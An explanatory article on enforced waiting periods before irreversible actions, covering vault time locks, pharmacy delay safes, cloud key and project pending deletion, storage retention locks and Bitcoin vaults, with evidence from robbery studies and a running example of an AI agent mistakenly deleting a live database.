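# Enforced Waiting Periods Before Irreversible Actions: Vault Time Locks, Pending Deletion, Retention Locks and Cryptocurrency Timelocks

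## What a time-delay interlock is and what the waiting is for

A time-delay interlock blocks a step until a set time has passed. Bank vaults have had time locks since the nineteenth century. These are clocks inside the door that keep it shut until a preset hour, even to staff who know the combination. Many pharmacies now keep narcotics in safes with delay locks, which open only some minutes after someone enters the correct code. Cloud computing companies wait days or weeks before destroying certain things a customer has asked to delete. Storage services let customers forbid the deletion of a file until a chosen date, and Bitcoin owners can put their coins under arrangements that delay every withdrawal.

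In engineering, an interlock enforces an order of events. Leveson (2006), in *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, lecture notes for a system-safety course at MIT, says an interlock can keep an event from occurring inadvertently, keep it from occurring while some condition holds, or make one event come before another. Her examples include a pressure-sensitive mat that shuts off a robot when somebody comes near, and the gates at a railway crossing. The design writer Donald Norman's term "forcing function", a constraint that stops people from continuing until they have done something else, covers much of the same ground. In a time-delay interlock, the only condition is that the clock has not yet run out. Unlike the pressure mat, which detects a person in danger, the clock detects nothing about the step it is delaying, so any judgement about whether that step is a mistake has to come from people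 or other machinery while the clock runs.

An action is irreversible if nobody can restore what was there before. Deleting an encryption key is about the clearest example in computing. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, stores customers' keys in a service called KMS. Once AWS has deleted a key, nobody can read the data encrypted under it, even if the encrypted files are still on disk. But deleting a key isn't always irreversible. For some types of key, a customer who supplied the key material and kept a copy can create an equivalent key.

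An agent is an AI system that carries out instructions in ordinary language by calling software tools on its own, for example to list files, run commands or delete data. Suppose a retailer asks an agent to clear out unused test databases, and the agent sends a request to delete the live customer database, whose name differs from the test copy's by two letters. A tired employee could send the same request, and designers built most of the delays described below with employees, customers and thieves in mind.

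### The five parts of a delay

For the retailer, the waiting period starts with the request to delete, and whether there is a wait at all depends on which request the agent sends. Google Cloud customers can run an Oracle database inside a project, which is the container for their machines, data and permissions. According to Google Cloud's *Shut down and restore a project with Oracle resources*, deleting the project starts a recovery period, but deleting the database directly destroys it immediately and permanently. Google keeps billing for the database during the recovery period, which gives customers a reason to delete it directly. AWS offers no immediate option for its keys, and deletes one only after the customer has scheduled the deletion and a mandatory wait has passed. With vault clocks and storage locks, the wait starts when someone sets the lock, on closing the door or storing the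 file, so it doesn't depend on a request for the dangerous step.

A waiting period needs a length and a rule about who may change it. AWS lets customers choose a wait of 7 to 30 days before a key is deleted. The default is 30 days, and the actual wait can be up to 24 hours longer. Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects* gives a fixed 30 days. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes a retention period that customers can set in S3, Amazon's file storage service, and that does not start until they release a hold. If the period is one year, the earliest deletion date stays a year away while the hold is on. S3 also has a "legal hold", which blocks deletion until an authorised user removes it. It has no end date, so it is an interlock but not a time-delay one.

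During the waiting period, an object marked for deletion is in a pending state and can still be restored. The retailer's project would stop working as soon as the request went through, and AWS likewise blocks all encryption and decryption with a key that is pending deletion. Engineers use the term "soft delete" for a deletion that hides or disables data but keeps it recoverable for a set time. The object does not have to stop working to be recoverable, but stopping it is useful because people who depend on the database will start to complain while there is still time to restore it. A file under a retention lock, a storage setting that forbids deletion until a set date, stays in ordinary use because the lock blocks only deletion and overwriting.

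Cancelling a scheduled deletion saves the object, while cancelling a retention lock exposes it to deletion. So it makes sense to let fairly many people cancel deletions and few people cancel locks. On Google Cloud a project's owners can restore it, and the permission to restore is separate from the permission to delete, so the retailer could let its watchful colleagues restore projects without letting them delete any. For S3's retention locks AWS offers two settings. In "governance" mode, users with a special permission can lift the lock early. In "compliance" mode nobody can lift the lock early or shorten the period, including the root user, the most powerful login on the account, though the period can be extended. At the American pharmacy chain CVS Health, nobody can override the delay on the safes either.

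The fifth part is what happens when the delay ends. AWS deletes the key with its aliases and records, and Google deletes the project with everything in it, both without a further request from the customer. An expired retention lock only makes it possible for someone to delete the file. Some electronic safes require the code a second time after the delay and stay locked if nobody enters it.

### When silence protects and when it permits

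These devices fall into two groups, depending on what happens when the wait ends. Time locks and retention locks stop blocking a step but do not carry it out. Veto delays carry out the step unless someone has objected.

Every night the retailer copies its customer database into S3 storage under a 90-day retention lock. If the whole IT department is on holiday for 31 days and the agent tries to delete one of these copies on the tenth day of its lock, S3 returns an access-denied error. (If the request doesn't name a version of the file, S3 reports success but only adds a marker on top, and the locked version remains underneath.) But if the agent shuts down the project that holds the live database on the first day of the holiday, the project is gone when the department returns. The shutdown is subject only to a veto delay, so it becomes permanent unless someone objects in time, while the retention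 lock protects the copy without anyone having to act.

Leveson divides safety devices into passive safeguards, which protect a system simply by being present, and active safeguards, which require somebody or something to detect the hazard and correct it. In her account, active safeguards depend on less reliable mechanisms of detection and recovery, while passive ones restrict the designer more and are not always feasible. A retention lock is passive and a veto delay is active. The retention lock also has the drawbacks she describes. The retailer cannot remove a locked copy early even for a good reason, and a lock against overwriting suits an archive much better than a live database, whose records change whenever a customer moves house. The protection also expires, so from the ninety-first day an agent that tries again can delete the copy if its account has the necessary permission.

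Bitcoin vaults and delay locks on safes fit neither family neatly. OpenSats' *Vaults*, a short reference entry from a charity that funds open-source Bitcoin software, describes arrangements that split a withdrawal into stages. An initial transaction starts the withdrawal and a delay, during which the owner can use a recovery path to move the coins to safety. The delay relies on a timelock, a condition that blocks a transaction until a given time or until the ledger reaches a given length. Spark's *Bitcoin Vaults*, a vendor's guide, puts the typical wait at 24 hours to several days, after which the person withdrawing the coins must send a final transaction. A delay lock on a safe is similar, since someone must still open the door after the wait. If nobody takes that last step, nothing is lost. But a thief will take it, so the theft goes through unless someone intervenes, as in a veto delay.

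| Device | Typical wait | Who may cancel | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lock on a bank vault | Until a preset hour, such as the next opening time | Nobody, once the door is shut | Staff can open the door with the combination |
| Delay lock on a safe | Some minutes, usually under an hour | Nobody can skip the wait at CVS Health | Whoever has the code can open the safe |
| Pending deletion of an encryption key (AWS) | 7 to 30 days; 30 by default | Authorised users can call off the deletion | AWS deletes the key |
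| Pending deletion of a project (Google Cloud) | 30 days | Project owners can restore it | Google deletes the project and its contents |
| Retention lock on a stored file (AWS) | Days or years, as the customer sets | Nobody in compliance mode; users with a special permission in governance mode | The file becomes deletable |
| Timelock in a Bitcoin vault | 24 hours to several days | The owner, through the recovery path | The person withdrawing can take the coins |

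### Three uses of the time

A pharmacy's time-delay safe is meant to deter robbers by making them wait. CVS Health says robbers want to get in and out as fast as they can, and it posts signs to warn them about the safes. Lisa Warinner, an asset protection manager at Walgreens, gave the same reasoning in ABC30's *Walgreens installs time-delay safes to deter thieves*, saying that robbers "have to stick around for the safe to open". A bank vault's time lock extends the wait overnight, so a gang that has forced the combination out of an employee still can't open the vault until the set time. Waiting would matter little to robbers if nobody were coming, so the device relies partly on the chance that an alarm will bring the police. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, advises treating all locks "as delay devices only" because skill or force can defeat any of them, and says their effectiveness depends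 on using them with alarms, other barriers and a response.

Waiting does not deter the agent that has picked the wrong database. It has no getaway to make, and thirty days burden it no more than thirty seconds. A thief at home with a stolen password can also wait. Against either of them, the delay helps only if another person notices the problem in time. Bitcoin vaults are designed to allow for this. OpenSats writes that a vault turns the theft of a key "from an instant loss into a security incident with response time". Google emails the user who requested the shutdown and any technical contacts the customer has listed. AWS customers can set up an alarm that warns them when a person or program tries to use a key that is pending deletion. Both warnings depend on preparation. If the retailer never listed a technical contact, Google's only email goes to the account the agent was using, and quite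 possibly nobody reads mail there.

The quantity to compare with the waiting period is the detection time, which runs from the mistaken action until someone able to stop it recognises the mistake. Write D for the detection time, R for the time it takes to carry out the cancellation and W for the waiting period. A veto delay saves the database only if

D + R < W.

Leveson likewise writes that protection systems need an early warning, with enough time between the detection of the hazard and the loss. Suppose the first person to notice that the customer data is missing is someone who runs a report from it every two weeks. A 7-day wait can easily expire between two reports, but a 30-day wait cannot. If staff use the data only once a quarter, even 30 days may be too short.

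The waiting period also gives the requester time to reconsider. AWS advises customers to use it to make sure that they do not need the key, now or later, and to disable the key instead of deleting it if they are unsure. This is sensible advice for people, since somebody who sent a request in a hurry on Friday may remember on Monday what the database was for. But it assumes that the requester will think about the request again and know something new by then. An agent that has finished its task does not return to the request unless somebody sets it to do so, and if it checks again with the same wrong idea of which database is which, it may well confirm the deletion.

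### Prompts, approval gates and backups

A company that wants to keep its customer database has other safeguards to choose from, and each fails in its own way.

A confirmation prompt makes the requester approve an action again when they request it. Google's web console requires the user to type a project's ID before shutting the project down. The AWS console has a box to tick beside a statement that the keys will become unusable immediately, and it warns how many of the selected keys were recently used. That count is more helpful than a bare "are you sure?" because it can be new information to the requester. But prompts mostly catch slips, such as a click on the wrong row, and do little about mistaken beliefs. A person or agent who wrongly believes they are deleting the test database will still type the requested ID correctly. Software may not encounter the prompt at all, since Google also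 accepts the shutdown as a single web request with the project's ID in the address.

An approval gate blocks an action until someone else approves it. If the IT department were on holiday, the database would survive because nobody would have approved its deletion. But if the agent requests a hundred deletions and only one is wrong, someone still has to read all hundred, and the work stops whenever the approver is away. The approver may also read the later requests less carefully. Leveson warns that people become insensitive to warning signals that sound too often, and routine approvals seem similar. A veto delay is more convenient because nobody has to review correct requests, but it doesn't ensure that anyone reviews the wrong ones either. A company can use both, starting the delay after approval so that a hasty approval can still be corrected.

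A backup does not stop the deletion, but it lets the retailer restore the previous night's copy and lose at most a day of orders, even if nobody notices the mistake within 30 days. This works only if the copy still exists, and an agent with permission to delete the database may well have permission to delete the copies too. A retention lock prevents the agent from deleting them, and AWS suggests using one as a recovery window against ransomware or accidental deletion. The lock does not help if the agent has scheduled the deletion of the key that encrypts the backups. The locked copies would become unreadable once AWS deleted the key, so the retailer would have to save them during the 7 to 30 days before that happened.

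## Time locks and delay locks on vaults and safes

By about 1870 a good American combination lock could hold off most burglars until morning, so gangs turned to the people who knew the combination. They seized a cashier at home after dark, marched him to the bank and threatened him until he opened the safe. In an 1881 patent ruling, *Yale Lock Manuf'g Co. and Others v. Norwich Nat. Bank*, Judge Shipman of the federal Circuit Court in Connecticut dated the start of these "masked burglaries" to 1866 and wrote that the alarmed public demanded a remedy. In 1876 robbers held the cashier of the Northampton National Bank, in Massachusetts, in his house and demanded the combination of the vault. They took $1.6 million in cash and bonds, according to Mass Moments' *February 28, 1876*.

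Threatening a cashier is useless only if the cashier can't open the door. A better combination lock would not have helped, because the cashier would still have known the numbers, and a gang could have defeated a second lock by seizing both of the people who knew the combinations.

### Two locks on one set of bolts

*The Glory Of American Locks*, in Invention & Technology, dates clockwork locks that kept everyone out to at least 1831, but bankers were reluctant to buy a lock that shut out the owner along with the thief. Amos Holbrook patented one in 1857, and a bank in Milford, Massachusetts, installed it the next year. *A brief history of the time lock industry*, a collector's account, reports that it ran there without incident for eight years. Invention & Technology credits Holbrook's lock with foiling a burglary in 1858, possibly at a second bank in Holliston. The lock sold badly, and Holbrook's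 business made fewer than a dozen.

Bankers did buy the time lock made by James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York. According to Safeguard Safes' *The Origins of the S&G Time Lock*, he built his first one in 1873 from lock parts and two kitchen clocks. On 26 May 1874 he installed it himself on the vault door of the First National Bank in Morrison, Illinois, which used it for nearly forty years. Safeguard Safes, which sells locks, calls it the first time lock on a bank vault door, although Holbrook's lock had protected a bank's money sixteen years earlier. Sargent's company began general sales in 1874 with a model priced at about $400, and a time lock could cost as much as the safe it was fitted to.

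Judge Shipman gave a different reason for the slow sales of earlier time locks. Once the clock released the door, nothing else held it shut, so the owner had to be there at that hour or leave the money unprotected. Some owners used two doors, one with a time lock and the other with a combination lock, but this was very expensive. Sargent put both locks on the same door and made them work independently.

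Turning a handle on a vault door slides a set of thick bars, called the boltwork, into the frame to hold the door shut. Sargent's two locks each put an obstruction, which locksmiths call a dog, in the way of the bars, and the handle can draw the bars back only when both obstructions are clear. At closing time a clerk opens the small case of the time lock, on the inner face of the door, sets the obstruction and winds the clocks for the number of hours the bank will be shut, such as fifteen if it closes at five in the afternoon and opens at eight the next morning. The clerk then shuts the door, throws the bolts and locks the combination dial. In the design that Sargent's company adopted in 1877, the time lock's obstruction is a weight that drops to the bottom of the case when the clocks run down, leaving a gap for the bars to slide into. After the time lock releases in the morning, only the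 combination lock secures the door until evening.

The time lock sits entirely on the inside of the door and needs no hole through it, so a burglar who can punch a combination lock out of position from the outside still cannot reach the clock. Earlier makers had joined the clock and the combination lock in one mechanism, and Sargent argued in his patent that force applied to the dial would then wreck the clock as well.

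Sargent's rival Samuel Little designed a lock that needed less attention. Its clock turned a disc with a gap in the rim, and a lever rested on the edge. When the gap came round, the lever dropped into it and freed the bolts. When the gap had passed, the lever rose and blocked them again. The owner set the times when the bolts were freed and blocked by adjusting the length and position of the gap. Another device kept the bolts blocked every seventh day, when the bank was shut.

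Someone has to set the hours, and that person can defeat the lock. If a dishonest clerk sets the clocks for two hours instead of fifteen, the time lock releases the bolts at seven in the evening, and a gang with the combination can open the vault. Emory Stockwell, an inventor whose patent the Yale company owned, described this weakness in 1876. He put a locked cover over the hour settings, with holes for winding the clocks, so that an employee could start the wait but not change its length. Judge Shipman thought the idea too obvious to deserve a patent.

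The ruling also describes an attempted burglary in Great Barrington, Massachusetts, that tested Sargent's combination. The burglars forced a man to open a combination lock, heard the time lock ticking behind it, and gave up. Because they could hear the ticking, they did not have to rely on his word that he could not open the door.

### Northfield, 1876

On 7 September 1876, Jesse James's gang tried to rob the bank at Northfield, Minnesota. The OCC, the US bank regulator, relates in *Attack on Northfield National Bank* that the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, insisted he could not open the safe because of its time lock. The safe was actually unlocked, but nobody in the gang tried it, and the robbers left with $26.70 while $15,000 in cash lay in the vault.

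Heywood's exact words are uncertain. In *The Northfield Tragedy*, a booklet published the same year, Hanson has him say only that he could not open the safe. Both accounts agree that he refused and that a robber killed him. In Hanson's version, the men held a knife to his throat, fired a pistol beside his ear and struck him to the floor, which suggests they were not convinced that a time lock was keeping the safe shut. Meanwhile, the townspeople had found guns and started shooting, and the gang fled. According to *Joseph Lee Heywood* in the Athol Daily News, the whole raid lasted seven minutes.

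The imaginary lock kept the money safe because the robbers had no time to check whether it existed, but it did not protect Heywood. A lock that staff can't open makes it pointless to threaten them, but a robber who suspects a lie still has a reason to try. Staff are therefore safer if robbers know about the lock before they come in, or can confirm it without the cashier's help, as the burglars at Great Barrington could.

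### Lockout and the spare clock

If a time lock's clock stops, the bank can be locked out of its own vault and may have to break in to reach the money. Sargent and his main competitor, Yale, guarded against this by fitting two clock movements, either of which could release the bolts. Holbrook had done the same in 1858.

A simple sum shows how much a second movement can help. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a movement stops before the set hour once in every 1,000 windings, and that a bank winds its lock 250 times a year. With a single movement, the yearly chance of at least one lockout is

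1 − (1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

With two movements, both have to stop during the same wait. If their failures are independent, that happens once in 1,000 × 1,000 windings, and the yearly chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.001²)^250 ≈ 0.00025, or 0.025%.

A bank with one movement would expect a lockout about every four years, and a bank with two about every 4,000.

The second figure depends heavily on the assumption that the two movements fail independently. If only one failure in a hundred came from a cause that stopped both movements together, such as bad oil or a careless repair, the yearly chance of lockout would rise to about 0.27%, eleven times as high. Sargent's company had a shared fault of this kind almost at once. According to *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York*, another page by the same collector, the dials on its first locks were marked up to 48 hours, but the springs were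 too weak to run that long. The company wrote to the few banks that had bought one, told them not to wind past 46 hours, and changed the dials. Both movements in a lock had the same weak springs, so if a bank wound both to 48 hours, both could have stopped.

Two movements also make it more likely that the door will open early. Either movement can release the bolts, so the faster clock sets the opening time. If each movement ran badly fast once in 1,000 windings, the yearly chance of at least one early release would be 22% with one movement and about 39% with two. A clock that gains a few minutes overnight does little harm, but if a clerk closing the vault at five in the afternoon winds one dial for fifteen hours and the other for five, the bolts will come free at ten that night. With Sargent's arrangement, the combination lock still holds the door. A gang holding the cashier would get in,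 but only if it happened to come on the right night. A banker who expected to open the vault every working day and to meet kidnappers rarely or never had good reason to accept more early openings in exchange for fewer lockouts.

Makers added a third movement in the late 1880s and later a fourth. In the calculation above, a third independent movement would cut the yearly chance of lockout to about one in four million, but no bank could have noticed the difference between that and one in 4,000. The collector thinks the larger locks sold partly because a tiny lock looked wrong on a massive door and a large one earned more. The larger locks could also keep protecting the vault during repairs. In the early locks both movements shared a single plate, so a technician had to remove both to repair one, which left the vault without a time lock. With three separate movements, the technician could remove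 one and leave two running.

Joseph Hall, another maker, sold cheaper locks with one clock movement and an elaborate override in case it stopped. These locks had limited success. If the owner can work an override from outside the door, a kidnapper can demand it, so the lock no longer protects the cashier.

Banks also paid for upkeep. The collector reproduces a Yale receipt from 1888 and puts the yearly inspection at about $10, with another $5 for insurance against the cost of a lockout. He also claims that no properly maintained mechanical lock with two or more movements has ever had a documented lockout. That fits the arithmetic, but "properly maintained" excludes neglect, the most common reason a good clock fails, and the absence of documented cases is weak evidence because banks had no reason to publicise embarrassing lockouts. Makers tried electronic time locks in the 1970s, but battery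 and component failures caused lockouts often enough that big vaults mostly kept their mechanical clocks.

### Delay locks for opening hours

A time lock gives no protection during the working day. The Northfield gang came in the afternoon, when a real time lock would normally have released the bolts hours before. A bank, shop or pharmacy has to open its safe repeatedly while the public is inside, so it needs a delay lock, which starts a new wait at each request and keeps it short enough to be practical.

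*Holdup Delay Locks* (Dunckel, 1988) gives a wait of 4 to 30 minutes, usually 15. The user then has 2 to 3 minutes to make the last turn of the dial, which draws back the bolt. Otherwise the lock closes again and the user has to start over. With a 15-minute delay, a pharmacist who dials at 9:00 can open the safe from 9:15 until about 9:18. If she is busy with a customer until 9:20, she has to dial again and wait until at least 9:35.

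The opening period keeps a safe from staying openable all day when someone dials and forgets, but it is also the weak point. Dunckel warns that if employees are inattentive, anyone can get into the safe during those minutes without knowing the combination. If a pharmacy opens its safe ten times in a ten-hour day and it stays openable for three minutes each time, a robber who arrives at random has a 5% chance (30 minutes out of 600) of meeting no delay. A robber who has learned from watching the counter for a few mornings that the pharmacist always dials at nine can arrive at 9:15 and wait for her to open the safe.

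Dunckel therefore recommends that the business keep the safe out of public view and that staff give no hint of how long the delay is. The business can also use two safes, a convenient one within reach and one with the delay lock where customers can't see it. A robber who empties the convenient one gets only what the shop keeps there for immediate use.

Many businesses advertise their delay locks, because a delay can't deter a robber who doesn't know about it. If he learns of it only after drawing a weapon, he may stay, with frightened people in the room, until the safe opens. But a robber who knows how long the delay is can plan around it, so advertising the delay while keeping its length secret seems the best compromise.

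### What the robbery counts show

If delays deter robbers, shops that install them should be robbed less often. In *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops* (1990), Clarke, a criminologist, and McGrath, the director of Australia's police research unit, looked for this effect at the roughly 430 off-track betting shops of the state betting agency in Victoria. They compared armed robberies of the shops with robberies of banks and of commercial premises generally. The agency had introduced three measures and put up notices about them at the entrances. In late 1980 it gave the selling staff cash boxes with time locks, in late 1981 it limited each cash drawer to A$500, and in late 1987 it fitted adjustable time locks to the main safes.

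| Year | Betting shops | Banks | All commercial premises (firearm robberies only) | Measure introduced late in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 40 | 35 | 303 | |
| 1980 | 47 | 44 | 343 | Time-locked cash boxes |
| 1981 | 20 | 40 | 273 | A$500 limit on drawers |
| 1982 | 16 | 60 | 304 | |
| 1983 | 11 | 104 | 400 | |
| 1984 | 14 | 96 | 295 | |
| 1985 | 16 | 86 | 324 | |
| 1986 | 10 | 81 | 400 | |
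| 1987 | 28 | 129 | 437 | Time locks on main safes |
| 1988 | 14 | 61 | 262 | |

Betting-shop robberies fell from 40 in 1979 to 14 in 1988, while bank robberies rose from 35 to 61. The police counts are probably sound, since they closely matched the agency's own records, and the number of outlets hardly changed. The cause of the fall is less certain. The best evidence on the time-locked cash boxes comes from 1981, when they were in place but the drawer limit was not yet. Betting-shop robberies dropped by 57% that year, against 9% for banks and 20% for commercial premises as a whole. Even so, the drop may not be due to the delay alone, because the boxes also gave staff somewhere to put money that would otherwise lie in an open drawer. From 1982, the figures also include any effect of the drawer limit.

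Smaller takings may deter robbers even without a delay. Clarke and McGrath cite a study of American 7-Eleven stores in which most robbers interviewed said they would not risk a robbery for less than US$100. In the betting shops, the average sum stolen more than halved between 1979 and 1980, before the cash boxes could have had much effect, so something else was already reducing the sums stolen.

The main safes provide a second test of the delay, but the 1988 figures are weak evidence that it worked. Betting-shop robberies halved in the year after the agency fitted the time locks, but bank robberies fell by 53% and commercial robberies by 40%. Clarke and McGrath acknowledge that the drop may reflect a general decline. They are more encouraged by early 1989, when the shops had a single robbery, which netted A$5, and they suggest that criminals took time to learn about the new safes. That is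 possible, but half a year of data is little evidence for it.

Clarke and McGrath also estimated that the cash boxes paid for themselves. Fitting them to about 400 shops cost A$360,000. They calculated that without the boxes, robbers would have taken A$771,209 from 1981 to 1986, rather than the A$157,064 they did take. The saving after costs was just over A$250,000. But this estimate attributes the whole difference to the boxes, because it assumes that betting-shop robberies would otherwise have followed the trend at other premises and that each would have netted as much as in 1979 and 1980.

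Clarke and McGrath report contrary evidence from Florida, in a 1988 conference paper by R. D. Hunter on convenience stores whose signs announced a drop safe or a time-release safe and said that the clerk had little cash. Robbers were no less likely to rob these stores than others. This seriously weakens the claim that notices deter, because would-be robbers should have seen the signs. However, if owners in dangerous neighbourhoods were the most likely to buy the safes and put up the signs, the higher risk there could have masked a real benefit.

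A real fall in robberies at one kind of shop may not mean fewer robberies overall. Australian robbers have told interviewers that they would turn to other premises if their usual targets became harder to rob. Clarke looked for this between banks and other premises in Victoria and found no sign of it, but a study that counts robberies only where locks were installed cannot detect such a shift.

### Pharmacies in British Columbia and elsewhere

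*An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies* (Andresen, Mann and colleagues, 2019) is the most detailed study. It concerns British Columbia, where on 15 September 2015 the regulator of pharmacists began requiring every community pharmacy to keep its narcotics in a metal safe with a delay of at least five minutes. The study used monthly police counts of robberies up to April 2017, starting in 2001 for the city of Vancouver and in 2006 for three other regions. It used a regression that allowed for season, the length of the month and the long-run trend to test whether robberies dropped suddenly when the rules began or started to fall from month to month afterwards.

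Andresen and colleagues found a sudden drop in robberies in Vancouver, of 83% in the full model and 94% in a smaller model with only the statistically significant variables. There was no sudden drop in the rest of the Lower Mainland (the region around the city) or in the province's interior. In the smaller models, robberies in both areas fell by about 20% per month after the change, but the interior result is significant only at a lenient threshold. They found no effect on Vancouver Island, which they attribute to the small number of robberies there making any change hard to detect.

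The Vancouver percentages are uncertain. The standard error on the 83% estimate implies a 95% confidence interval of about 30% to 96%. The 94% estimate comes from the simpler model, in which robberies would have kept rising by 2.6% a month, or about 37% a year, without the new rules. But robberies seem to have started falling in 2014, a year before the rules. Andresen and colleagues think this apparent early decline reflects two months in 2013 with unusually many robberies. If they are wrong, both the projection and the 94% estimate are too high.

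The rules that required the safes also required security cameras with at least 30 days of recordings, motion sensors, and signs stating that the pharmacy had cameras, few of the targeted drugs and a time-delay safe. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of the delay from the effects of the other measures. Robbers might have stayed away because of the cameras, or because they read that there was little to steal. Andresen and colleagues also mention fentanyl, which was entering the local market from elsewhere, as a possible substitute for stolen pills, though they doubt that it explains the fall. The police leaders they asked knew of no change in policing that would explain it. The researchers had no usable figures for burglaries, so they could not tell whether thieves had switched to breaking in at night.

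Of the five researchers, Stephen Thacker worked for the Vancouver police, which supplied the data, and Bob Nakagawa worked for the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia, the regulator that wrote the rules and paid for the study. The paper declares no competing interests, on the ground that the regulator played no part in the design, data collection or analysis. These connections do not make the numbers wrong, but the regulator did have something to gain. It credits the evaluation with helping it win a regulatory award in 2018.

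The paper's abstract claims strong evidence that the rules caused the fall, but its conclusion concedes that the design does not support a causal claim. The stronger version has been repeated more widely. When the Alberta College of Pharmacy made time-delayed safes compulsory, it said that British Columbia's standards had reduced pharmacy robberies by 94%, without mentioning the cameras or the other regions.

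Police and companies have also published simpler comparisons. Toronto police counted 49 pharmacy robberies in 2021, 123 in 2022 and 94 in 2023. Global News (2024) reported that police had counted 10 so far that year, compared with 60 by the same date in 2023, and that they credited the safes. Pharmacies had also invested in cameras and panic alarms. By the police's figures, only 34 robberies occurred in the rest of 2023, so the rate had fallen well before the announcement. Without the dates on which the pharmacies installed their safes, it is impossible to tell whether the safes preceded the decline.

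CVS Health reported in April 2023 that robberies had fallen by 70% in Indianapolis after it introduced time-delay safes there in 2015, and that robberies at its stores with safes had since fallen by 50%. It gave no method or comparison group. The company had chosen Indianapolis because robberies there were high, and robberies often fall after an unusually bad year even without intervention.

The robbery counts make it fairly likely that delays keep some robbers away, but the size of the effect is unclear. Robberies fell sharply in Victoria, Vancouver and Toronto, but each had other measures running at the same time, and Florida saw no benefit. If the effect is real, the best explanation is that robbers need to leave quickly. British Columbia's five-minute minimum would give police little time to arrive, but for a robber who expects to leave within two minutes, it more than doubles the time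 in which something can go wrong. Such a delay deters people who know of it beforehand and can't risk waiting. None of the studies counted robberies that police interrupted while a safe was still shut, so they don't show how often a delay gives police time to act.

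## Pending deletion of encryption keys and cloud projects

A waiting period doesn't deter someone at a desk from deleting an encryption key, so cloud companies' delays help only if other people notice the mistake in time. Whether they do depends largely on what happens to the key or project during the wait.

### Why losing a key loses the data

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. If nobody has the key, every copy of the data is unreadable. Companies sometimes delete data by destroying its key, which is quicker than tracking down every copy of a large set of records. Google Cloud's *Destroy and restore key versions* calls data lost this way "crypto-shredded".

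One key can protect a great deal of data. When a customer encrypts a virtual disk on AWS, for example, AWS generates a separate data key for that disk and uses it to encrypt everything written there. AWS stores the data key with the disk in encrypted form, and decrypting it requires the customer's main key in KMS. If the retailer from the earlier examples has 200 encrypted disks, it may have 200 data keys and a single KMS key. If an agent deletes the KMS key, all 200 disks become unreadable, along with any backups encrypted under the same key, even though the agent never touched the disks.

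Before deleting a key, a customer can't easily tell how much data would be lost. AWS keeps no record of how many items a customer has encrypted under a key, so the customer has to work it out from past use. Keeping a private copy of the key usually doesn't prevent the loss. Disks use symmetric keys, where the same key encrypts and decrypts, and KMS ties everything encrypted under a symmetric key to details unique to that KMS key. A customer who loads the copy into a new KMS key therefore still can't decrypt the old data. A copy can produce a working replacement only for HMAC keys, which authenticate messages, and asymmetric keys, which have a public half and a private half.

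### From the request to the deletion

Suppose the retailer's agent is deleting old keys to save money, concludes that nobody uses the key for the customer database, and asks AWS to delete it. According to AWS's *Control access to key deletion*, usually only key administrators can schedule or cancel a deletion, but anyone with full administrator access to the account can also do both. If the retailer runs the agent under an administrator's login, the agent can schedule the deletion.

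AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion* describes a request that identifies the key and can set a waiting period in whole days. The default is 30 days. The reply gives the date and time after which AWS will delete the key. In AWS's example, the caller requests a 7-day wait shortly after midnight on 10 December 2016. The deletion date in the reply is the start of 18 December, almost eight days later, because AWS allows itself an extra day.

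From then on, the key is in one of a small number of states:

| State of the key | Can programs use it? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Enabled | Yes | Someone disables it or schedules its deletion |
| Disabled | No | Someone enables it or schedules its deletion; there is no deadline |
| Pending deletion | No | Someone cancels, which leaves the key disabled, or AWS deletes it when the wait ends |
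| Pending replica deletion | No | Someone cancels, or the wait begins once copies in other regions are gone |
| Deleted | No | Nothing |

While a deletion is pending, AWS also refuses requests to enable or disable the key, or to schedule its deletion again. So the agent can't shorten a 30-day wait by sending a second request for 7 days. It could cancel the deletion and schedule a new one with a 7-day wait, but that wait would start from the new request.

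AWS records the scheduling of a key's deletion in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. Customers who want an alarm when something tries to use the key have to build it themselves from this log. AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* describes a filter that searches the log for the error message a program receives when it tries to use a key pending deletion. The alarm sends an email as soon as the filter finds one.

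The email shows that the alarm has gone from "OK" to "Alarm", but it doesn't name the key or the operation that failed, so someone has to look those up in the log. It also arrives only when the alarm changes state. If an agent has scheduled several keys for deletion and programs keep trying to use one of them, the alarm may stay on, and the first failure involving a second key would not trigger another email. A retailer that responds by cancelling one deletion could miss the others unless it reads the whole log.

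Cancelling takes one request, but AWS's *Cancel key deletion* states that the key comes back disabled. Until someone enables it in a separate step, the data is safe but programs that depend on the key will not work.

If nobody cancels, AWS deletes the key and makes a second log entry. An alert on the first entry, which AWS makes when the agent requests deletion, would be much more useful because it wouldn't depend on a program needing the key during the wait. It would also go off for every legitimate deletion, which is tolerable if the retailer deletes three keys a year but less so if it deletes three hundred.

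### Who sets the length of the wait

AWS lets the caller choose the waiting period, which is awkward because the delay is meant to give other people time to catch the caller's mistakes. An agent asked to cut costs might well choose the minimum of 7 days.

Customers can restrict this choice through policies, the written rules that KMS applies to each request involving a key. AWS offers a policy condition that limits the waiting period a caller may request. In AWS's example, KMS rejects any request for 21 days or fewer, so the caller must choose a period of 22 to 30 days. If the retailer had this rule, an agent that asked for 7 days would get an error and could try again with a longer period. The condition can't extend the wait beyond 30 days.

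In April 2026, AWS added a condition that lets a policy block anyone from deleting or disabling a key used within a chosen number of days (AWS, 2026). AWS's examples use 90 and 365 days. To support this, KMS now records the last successful operation with each key. Unlike a waiting period, which applies whether or not a key is in use, this rule responds to evidence that a particular deletion is a mistake. If the customer database's programs had used the key that morning, KMS would refuse the agent's request under such a policy, and there would be no pending deletion to cancel.

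AWS says it began tracking key use on 23 April 2026 in most regions, and that for an older key with no recorded use since then, KMS counts the days from the start of tracking. A retailer with a 365-day rule therefore can't delete any key created before that date until 24 April 2027, even one unused since 2019. This is inconvenient, but safer than deleting a key too early.

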